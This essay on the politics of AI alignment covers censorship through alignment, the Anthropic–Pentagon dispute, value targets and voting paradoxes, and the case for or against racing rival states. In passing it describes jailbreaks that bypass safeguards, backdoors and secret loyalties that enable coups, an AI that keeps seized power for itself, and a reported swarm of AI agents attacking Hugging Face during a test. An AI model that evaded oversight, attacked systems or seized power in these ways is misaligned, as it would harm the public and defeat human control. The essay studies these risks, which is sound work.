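The main Western example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ball and Hackemann report that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and that the model's tone soon shifted. They also write that Grok promoted claims about an alleged white genocide in South Africa. The shifts apparently came from changes to the system prompt. Some of these, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to make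 antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler.

### Would censors manage without alignment research?

These cases show that governments and owners use alignment methods to control information, but not how much alignment research has helped them do it, which a researcher needs to know when deciding whether to publish. Keyword lists are older than language models, and rewriting a system prompt takes no technical skill. The research probably matters most for further training and for the programs that check answers, where a more precise method lets a censor block one subject without ruining the rest of the model. Grok's praise of Hitler shows what can happen without that precision. A better method might have given its owner the slant he wanted without the praise, and users might then have taken longer to notice the slant.

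Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a ban deprives a country of a useful product, while a government that can align a model to its own views can censor it and still have the product.

Another objection is that courts and laws protect people, at least in liberal democracies. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict manipulation and require companies to report on how they manage it. Ball and Hackemann reply that this works only where states are willing and able to enforce the rules, even against foreign models. In the United States, the Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering companies to censor their models. But it might also protect a company that slants its own model, because the First Amendment gives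 private speech some protection.

At the other extreme, someone could conclude that alignment research should stop. They might argue that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, even jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, help protect freedom. People under a repressive government could use them to reach forbidden information, much as they use VPNs to get round internet censorship. Researchers who make models harder to jailbreak would weaken that protection.

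Ball and Hackemann take the worry seriously but reject the conclusion. They point to reported cases of people driven to suicide after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and to the help that criminals and terrorists could get from a model without safeguards. They expect the stakes to rise as AI systems act with less supervision. A jailbreak also works for anyone who finds it, so one that helps a dissident can also help a terrorist.

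They propose several ways to limit misuse. Developers could disclose their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. That won't help if the developer is beyond the reach of the law or the state is the censor, so they also want standard tests that outsiders can run on a model without its maker's cooperation. Schools could teach people to spot manipulation. Researchers could write more honestly about the harm their work might do. ICML's guidelines don't always encourage this, since they say that a simple statement will suffice in many cases.

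Ball and Hackemann also want to preserve competition between models. They doubt that any model can be completely neutral, and compare models to newspapers, where readers can choose among several with different views. Other researchers see competition between developers mainly as a danger, but here it protects users, because someone who suspects one model of hiding something can ask another. This protection is weakest where people need it most, since a reader in China can't legally turn to a model that the government has blocked. It also depends on the models being different. Tuning a model separately for each country is expensive, so a developer may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone.

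### Governments as customers

The American government has put pressure on AI companies mainly as a buyer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. As an example of the problem, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope, when users asked for pictures of them.

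Axios (2025) reported that Trump said at the signing that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and encouraged all American companies to join in rejecting it. His appeal to all companies goes further than the order itself, which says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

The order is much milder than the Chinese rules. It doesn't list questions that a model must refuse, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. A company can satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about its model's ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt, which is close to what Ball and Hackemann recommend. But the Federal Register text also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, so the government has taken a side in defining neutrality. A vendor that breaks the contract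 and fails to fix the breach may have to pay for removing its model. A vendor that sells the same model to the public has a reason to make the public version comply too.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US defence department are in dispute over who decides what an aligned model may refuse to do. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as The Vanguard USA reported in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

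In a statement, Anthropic argued that AI can assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into a complete picture of anyone's life. It also argued that current systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might eventually be critical for national defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said that in a narrow set of cases AI can undermine democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported.

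In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority quoted the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during military operations, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

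The majority's reasoning depends on alignment working. The Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that the judges noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and thought the department could reasonably fear that it would add more. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that its intentions didn't matter under this law. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

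Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

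The dispute shows that each side feared the other's control over AI. Anthropic feared what a government could do with a model that obeyed it completely, and the Pentagon feared what a company could do by deciding what the model would refuse. The dispute isn't evidence that the Pentagon has used AI for mass surveillance, but better alignment methods would make both fears more reasonable. Krueger similarly distinguishes aligning AI to its developers, which he thinks leads to extreme concentration of power, from aligning it to its users, which may lead to something like anarchy. He allows that society might adapt to user-aligned AI if the change were smooth enough.

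The case also complicates the argument for competition. A choice of models protects citizens from one company's censorship, but it also lets powerful customers avoid one company's ethical limits. If one company won't let the military use its model for something, the military can look for another that will.

### Taking power with obedient machines

The most extreme abuse would be for a few people to seize a government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined whether a small group could use AI to do this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites their work and explains why alignment could matter. A dictator currently needs other people to run the state, and they can refuse. If AI systems aligned with his commands could perform the state's key functions, he would no longer need those people.

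Plotters might not have to start out in charge. If AI controlled a country's military, someone might take it over through political manoeuvring, a cyberattack or a backdoor (a hidden way of making a system do what the attacker wants). An insider could also plant instructions while helping to build the AI.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical coup that begins inside an AI company. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system without proper oversight, and eventually start using it to consolidate their own power. This would take very few human conspirators, so there would be fewer people who might talk than in a traditional coup. Competition between public models wouldn't offer much protection, since outsiders can't compare a model they have never seen.

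Nobody has carried out such a coup, but these scenarios show why the choice of alignment target matters more as AI takes over jobs in which people can now refuse an order. A developer could try to replace that safeguard by training models to refuse to help anyone seize power. But the Washington court's majority worried about military models that refuse too much, and a government might see a model that can disobey its commanders as a defective weapon. Somebody would also have to decide which orders amount to seizing power, quite possibly during a crisis in which each side accuses the other of a coup.

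A commenter on the coup research pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it while it did so. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. The worked example above assumes that abuse happens only if people have kept control of AI, but a coup attempt could cause them to lose control.

The value of interpretability also depends on who uses it. Although Critch worried that it would speed up development, a tool that reveals what a model has learned might also be used to find a backdoor or a secret loyalty to the company's chief executive, but only if someone outside the executive's circle were allowed to run it.

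## The case that choosing values is part of the technical problem

Critch worries about what people will do with an alignment method once it exists. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks values enter earlier, while engineers are still building the method. If he is right, Shah's plan to develop a general method and let society choose the goals afterwards has a flaw, because the method will suit some goals better than others.

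### Can engineers add the values later?

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the view that researchers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. His doubts come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total numerical reward. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that creates the most happiness overall, has much the same structure, because in both the best action is the one with the highest expected total of good.

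Rights are harder to encode as rewards. A right is supposed to protect a person even when violating it would do more good in total. Suppose a hospital's AI earns points for benefiting patients, and its designers also want it to keep medical records confidential. If they subtract 100 points for a leak, the AI will leak a record whenever the expected benefit exceeds 100 points, which is the kind of trade-off a right is meant to prevent. If they make the penalty infinite, the AI can't take any action with even a tiny chance of causing a leak, which rules out most of what a hospital does. Designers can instead impose confidentiality as a separate constraint, but Gabriel notes that the most promising methods for this required designers to specify the constraints fully in advance and tended to satisfy them only approximately.

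He concluded in 2020 that it "seems possible" that the way people build AI influences which values they can put into it. Part of his argument is now weaker. He thought that theories like Kant's would be especially hard to implement because they require a machine to understand what a reason is, and today's language models can at least discuss reasons fluently. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, counts "relative technical tractability" among the attractions of deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions. But methods such as Constitutional AI still use their written principles to produce training feedback, and a model that learns from scores can still breach one rule slightly to get a better result on another.

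Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing values by having machines infer them from human behaviour. Gabriel replies that somebody still has to choose which humans the machine learns from, including whether to leave out sociopaths or which moral expert to use. People also often do things they shouldn't, so a perfect record of their behaviour wouldn't show how a machine ought to behave.

Developers of language models have acknowledged making such choices. InstructGPT's developers wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers" (quoted in Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 2026). *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which popularised the idea that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", lists open questions including whom an AI should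 be aligned to and how it should combine their wishes. It acknowledges that developers may implicitly favour certain answers when they train a model.

### From instructions to values

Gabriel considers six things an AI could be aligned with. A man with a gambling habit might tell his AI assistant to make him as much money as possible by Friday.

Suppose a gambler asks an AI assistant to make him money. An assistant aligned with his *instructions* might take him literally and defraud his neighbours. One aligned with his *expressed intentions* would understand that he meant legally and without losing the house. But intentions can be foolish or cruel, and an assistant that instead inferred his *revealed preferences* from his behaviour would see that he bets every night and help him keep gambling. Gabriel adds that people also have preferences about other people's private lives, and that people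 who have been deprived all their lives may learn to want less.

The assistant could instead serve his *informed preferences*, meaning what he would want if he were rational and knew the facts. He would probably want to stop gambling, but a rational, well-informed man can still want to ruin his brother. The assistant could also serve his *interests* by doing what is good for him, such as paying off his debts, but theft might be good for him too. The remaining option is to serve *values*, which means doing what the assistant morally ought to do, as the man or his society defines it.

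Gabriel prefers values as the target because moral principles can combine the other targets. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, the assistant would follow the man's wishes unless doing so hurt someone else. This approach doesn't require proof that moral facts exist, since in practice the AI would be aligned with people's *beliefs* about value.

People's moral beliefs differ, and Gabriel doesn't think discovering the true moral theory would help much. Reasonable people would still reject it, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He therefore looks for principles that people can accept as fair even while they disagree about morality, and calls the problem "political not metaphysical".

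### What preferences leave out

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who had argued with Shah in 2021, later wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* with three colleagues. It argues that preferences are a poor guide to even one person's values. People's preferences depend on how a choice is described, and some of their values may not be comparable on a common scale. A woman deciding between a job abroad and caring for her father may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them.

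Researchers who learn preferences from choices commonly assume that people choose like this:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The probability that a person chooses option *c* rises with its expected utility, a measure of how much they want it. β measures how reliably people pick what they want. They choose at random when β is zero and almost always pick the best option when it is large.

Now suppose that raters compare two answers, A and B, and 60% of the comparisons favour A. With β at 1, the formula makes A better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But there are at least two ways to get that 60%. Everyone might find the answers almost equally good and lean slightly towards A. Or 60% of people might always choose A, while the other 40% always choose B because A offends their religion. If developers pool the comparisons without recording who made them, they get the same number in both cases and train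 the model towards A. In the second case they have treated a religious disagreement as noise, perhaps without noticing. (Developers can keep track of who disagrees, and some methods do.)

Reliance on preferences seems common. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and judged that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% never defined values. But the sample was likely to overrepresent preferences, because it came from papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, mostly on learning from human feedback. The second figure is also less reliable because the readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

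*Beyond Preferences* proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A good tutor, for example, doesn't write a pupil's essay even if the pupil would prefer it. Different systems can have different standards, so society doesn't need to agree on everything at once. This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot that serves as both a tutor and a therapist. Under the proposal, a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, but people also disagree about what a good assistant would refuse to do.

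### Principles that people could share

Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rules for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended them. But while rights not to be harmed are widely accepted, they provide little guidance on what an AI should actively do. Rights *to* things, such as health care, would provide more guidance, but fewer people support them.

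Published codes of AI ethics offer another possible consensus. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but substantial disagreement about what they meant. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* warns that a global consensus has real value only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, a standard that a few companies writing "fairness" into their codes would not meet.

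The second way is Rawls's veil of ignorance. People imagine choosing rules for AI without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, open to human control. They might also insist that it benefit the world's poorest people before anyone calls it aligned. But the people behind the veil are imaginary, so somebody has to work out what they would choose, and philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

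The third way is to ask real people and combine their answers, by voting or some other method.

### Three groups and no winner

Combining answers can fail even when everyone is sincere and consistent. Suppose a country must decide how a chatbot should respond when users ask whether assisted dying is wrong. It could give its opinion, present both sides or refuse to answer. Three groups of equal size rank the options as follows:

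| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | opinion | both sides | refusal |
| Group 2 | both sides | refusal | opinion |
| Group 3 | refusal | opinion | both sides |

Group 3 thinks machines should stay out of moral questions, but would rather hear an honest opinion than have its convictions presented as one view among many.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer an opinion to both sides. Groups 1 and 2 prefer both sides to refusal. Groups 2 and 3 prefer refusal to an opinion. So whichever option the country picks, a two-thirds majority would prefer another. If the country votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting in effect chooses how the chatbot behaves.

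The French mathematician Condorcet discovered such cycles in the eighteenth century. In the twentieth, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result. No rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and also avoid making one person a dictator.

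Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites work based on results of this kind when he argues that alignment isn't well defined. I would claim only that "what the majority wants" isn't always well defined.

A developer can still choose a rule and check whether the model follows it. Cycles also don't always occur. If Group 3 ranked "both sides" second, that option would beat each of the others. The groups can also agree to rule out a fourth option, such as insulting the user, or they can each use a different chatbot.

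Scores can produce a winner where rankings can't. Suppose each group rates the options out of ten:

| | Opinion | Both sides | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Group 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 19 |

Refusal wins if ten points from one group mean as much as ten from another. But Group 1 can defeat refusal, the option it likes least, by raising its score for the "both sides" option from 6 to 10, which brings that option's total to 20. *Beyond Preferences* calls the attempt to maximise combined preferences "incentive incompatible", meaning that people can gain by misreporting what they want.

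### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that an AI set aside people's present disagreements and instead work out and act on their *coherent extrapolated volition*. Gabriel describes this as a combined version of what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, had matured together for longer and were "more the people we wished we were".

Such a target could remove a motive for fighting over who builds AI. If an American and a Chinese laboratory would start the same process and get the same result, neither country would have much to gain by winning. This would also ease the worry that asking whose values to use encourages a race.

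It works only if rivals believe the winner will really use the process, and a government that doesn't trust its rival to keep treaties is unlikely to trust its source code. Some people may also expect to dislike the answer. A religious leader who suspects that better-informed people would lose their faith has a reason to fight even an honest attempt. The three groups might also still form a cycle after becoming wiser, and the programmers would then have to decide what counts as a coherent result. A commenter raised a similar objection to Soares's plan.

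### Does a fair process only move the disagreement?

Gabriel's later work puts more weight on the process itself. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk based on work with Geoffrey Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticised both human intentions and "helpful, honest and harmless" as alignment targets. He thinks neither gives an AI enough guidance when it deals with many parties or takes seriously the need to justify its actions to them. In his view, the right target is whatever principles a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar approach to weighing the claims of users and society, and allows the principles to vary with local customs.

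Großmann finds Gabriel's proposal more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that it "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process". In a world vote on AI principles, for example, India would have about as much influence as the whole of Africa if each person had one vote, but only as much as Iceland if each state had one. Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should be represented, and admits that this could lead to a regress.

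Even people who accept the fair-process view disagree about fairness. The abstract of AI & Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* starts from Gabriel's position and argues that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, sometimes by using chance. If two patients need the only dose of a drug and one has a claim three times as strong, a weighted lottery would give her a 75% chance of getting it, whereas many doctors would just give it to her.

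Großmann is right that a fair process moves the disagreement to the choice of process, but this can still be very useful. Voters who will never agree about abortion often accept the result of an election, and they can use the same procedure to settle thousands of later questions. The objection is strongest where no accepted procedure exists, as in the world as a whole. A fair process is therefore a more realistic basis for an AI used by one democracy than for one used everywhere.

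### Alignment as a matter of institutions

Travis LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a fair process would leave other problems unsolved. He borrows a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Things can go wrong because the agent has the wrong objective, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because several principals want different things. Agreeing on a fair process helps mainly with the last of these.

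His main example is predictive policing. The police want less crime, but a program can't observe future crime, so its designers train it on past arrests. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but one has twice as many patrols. If arrests are proportional to patrols, it will also have twice as many arrests, and a program that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will maintain the imbalance indefinitely. A fair vote on the goal of reducing crime wouldn't fix this, because the arrest data would still depend on where the police patrol. The program affects residents, who usually can't inspect or correct it.

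LaCroix therefore wants institutions to deal with each source of trouble. Regulators and liability rules could influence which objectives developers choose, audits and incident reports could reveal what systems do, and public consultation could give affected people a say. He would ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He also expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general and reach more people. He contrasts chatbots with AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, which has a narrow goal and few people to satisfy. His expectation seems plausible, though he presents it as a claim about structure and doesn't test it.

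Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They wrote that "only a sociotechnical approach", which studies a system together with the people and organisations around it, could truly limit AI's dangers. They noted that companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

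"Only" is too strong if it means technical work achieves nothing by itself. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tests is useful under many different institutions. Lazar later put the point more modestly. According to Stanford University's account of a workshop he helped organise, he said the best hope for setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an understanding of incentives and power. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, including Krueger, 2025) likewise proposes extending AI safety research in this direction, and finds considerable overlap in what the different camps want.

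### Is a shared minimum enough?

People who disagree about assisted dying still agree that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. If preventing that is the most urgent job, perhaps researchers can leave disagreements about values for later. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Burns and others make this assumption under the heading "No need to solve human values". Burns's group aimed to align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid catastrophe, and thought they could do so without first settling philosophical questions about values.

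LaCroix argues that any value all humans share would be too abstract to use, because the set of shared values shrinks as more people are included. But people who disagree about many things can still share a few fairly concrete values, such as staying alive. An engineer can test whether a model tries to disable its monitor without taking a view on assisted dying.

Gabriel accepts part of the objection. He distinguishes the minimalist aim of keeping AI within some plausible range of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist aim of finding the best values for a whole society. He says we may "ultimately" need to go beyond the minimum, which is compatible with Shah's wish to start there. They differ more over whether waiting is safe. Smart and colleagues fear that current practices will become entrenched before anyone examines them. And if Gabriel is right about the simple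 thesis, a method developed only to prevent disasters may be hard to adapt to other aims.

The minimum also becomes unclear once risk is involved. Suppose a medical AI would save 10,000 lives a year but carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year, so someone who only counts lives would switch it on, but someone who believes that nobody may risk humanity's existence without its consent would leave it off. Engineers can work on reducing the risk without settling that disagreement, but somebody has to settle it before deciding that the risk is small enough.

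## Whether to outpace rival states or work with them on safety

A government may accept more risk from AI than it would like if it believes a rival will take the same risk anyway. In response, some alignment researchers want careful developers in democratic countries to stay ahead, so that they can slow down when it matters. Others think that trying to stay ahead creates much of the danger, and that rivals should work together on safety instead. The choice affects ordinary research decisions, such as whether to publish a training method or spend the next year on a way for two governments to check each other's data centres.

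### Lead first, then slow down

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for the United States staying ahead of China. He argued that with a lead of a year or two, it could use part of that time for extra alignment work at the most dangerous moment, but with a lead of only a month or two it would have to rush. He also wanted AI laboratories to guard their secrets much better.

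Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long held a similar view. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage in AI, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and then offer supportive countries a share of the benefits. His company has publicly argued for this ever since. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on where the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action against *distillation* (training one model on another's answers).

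Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies building the most capable models had to slow down. He had thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

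He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

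The industry received the essay more warmly than governments did. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to let in evaluators too. China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins".

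Amodei still wanted the United States to lead. By early December he had published a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In it, Amodei asks Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself, among other things, but he also backs bills meant to restrain China. He now argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it should do so while keeping China short of chips.

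Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic competes at the frontier partly to show other companies that responsible practices can succeed. Mowshowitz objects to this strategy because Anthropic's presence at the frontier gives those companies another reason to race. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, those companies become much more interested in it. That may well be true, but Mowshowitz notes that a company could have the same influence from second place.

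Someone who accepts the case for outpacing rival states has reason to be selective about what she publishes. Training from human feedback made models both better behaved and more useful, so publishing a similar advance today would help Chinese companies catch up. She might share it only with other laboratories in democracies. She could more safely publish a test that reveals whether a model is deceiving its overseers, since a rival that used the test would become less dangerous without becoming much stronger. She would also favour work that can improve the next model or two, because a lead of several months won't last through a ten-year research programme.

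### Is the lead long enough?

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as the best available estimate but adds about two months, because Epoch compares release dates and American companies often keep their most capable models in-house for months before releasing them.

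Seven months is much less than Aschenbrenner wanted, and less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for alignment. If American companies took two years to make progress that would otherwise take one, they would gain the extra year, but a rival that started seven months behind and kept up its old pace would finish five months ahead of them.

ChinaTalk answers that the rival would slow down, because much of its speed comes from following closely behind. The article compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. The companies distil American models, buy training data a few months late, when it is cheaper, and copy techniques that others have proven. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months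 ahead. It thinks distillation closes about half of that gap.

These figures allow a rough check on how much the United States could give up. Sixteen is four doublings, so if a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of a seven-month lead. If they gave up three quarters they would lose six and a half, which leaves almost nothing. (If distillation always recovers half the gap, however large the gap is, they would still be about three months ahead.)

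AI companies could finish their models at the usual speed and hold them back for testing. Say an American company finishes a model in January. If it releases the model at once, a Chinese company can learn from the model's answers and match it in August. If the American company tests the model until July, the Chinese company can't start learning from those answers until then, and might not match the model until the following February. By February, it would probably have built an equally good model without that help. ChinaTalk therefore expects that longer testing would preserve the real lead and might widen it.

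That is good news for anyone who wants governments to require testing before release. But it doesn't help with accidents inside the companies, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. ChinaTalk itself says that holding models back isn't pacing, since it doesn't slow the growth of their capabilities.

Chinese companies also seem to be least far behind in building models that write software with little supervision, where a small gap may be most dangerous. A model that is good at this can help build its successor or break into other people's computers. The skill is also hard to protect from copying. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and taking other precautions may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But a developer can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on those actions.

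So the United States can probably delay by a few months on its own without losing its lead. A delay of a year or two looks infeasible unless China also slows down, whether because it has less to copy, runs short of chips, or agrees to. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a further problem with all such estimates. They measure a lead in models, and nobody has shown how a lead of a few months turns into military domination, which also depends on energy, factories, engineers and allies.

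### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to. A state races because it thinks the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. But if its rival believes the same thing, the rival may go to war rather than lose. A race also leaves less time to learn how to control the system. And if the winner does control it, the few people in charge may be able to dominate their own country as well as others, so winning the race could end a country's democracy.

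They conclude that rival states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. Some invented numbers, which show how good each result is for one state, illustrate the difference:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. The state should hold back if *q* is more than one half. But if winning alone is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, which is always more than 3*q*, so the state should race however much it trusts the rival to hold back.

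So a lot depends on whether a state would rather win the race than have nobody run it. Trump's remark suggests he would rather win. Katzke and Futerman think that would be a mistake, given the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny.

*Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), also questions whether the prize is so large, because the winner might not be able to completely dominate the losers. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and makes technical safety research less likely to work. Cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could deliver most of the benefits people hope to get from racing.

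Together the two papers present a dilemma for someone like Aschenbrenner. If superintelligence is decisive, racing to it invites war, and if it isn't, there is less need to win. Amodei can partly avoid this by taking a middle view, that AI matters enough that democracies shouldn't fall behind but not so much that China would start a war over it. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China carries on. But the middle view supports a modest lead better than an overwhelming one, and Anthropic's paper on 2028 calls for a "commanding" lead.

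A researcher persuaded by the case against racing would share more safety research with rival states. If one country's accident can harm everybody, America benefits when Chinese developers have good methods for controlling their models. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. But those devices had only one use, and methods for controlling AI models can also be used for censorship.

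She might also choose different work, such as developing a reliable way to check what a rival is doing. That would raise *q* in the table above, and anything that raises *q* can make restraint the better choice.

### Which safety research can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of working with a rival on safety. The work might advance the most capable AI everywhere, which a state wouldn't want if it hoped to keep the benefits to itself. It might help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It might reveal other national secrets, as when researchers can't estimate the danger AI poses to a power grid without describing the grid. Or it might give the rival a chance to do harm directly, for example by hiding a backdoor in software both sides use.

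They rate four areas of research on each risk:

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
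| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

*Verification* means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It suits cooperation between rival states because the two sides can agree beforehand on what to check and learn little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also notice how the building is guarded, and a state that helps design the checking system may build in a way to cheat it. Developing the system in the open and paying people to find flaws would make cheating harder. Many of the methods are also immature. For instance, mathematical proofs that a system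 meets its specification don't yet work for language models.

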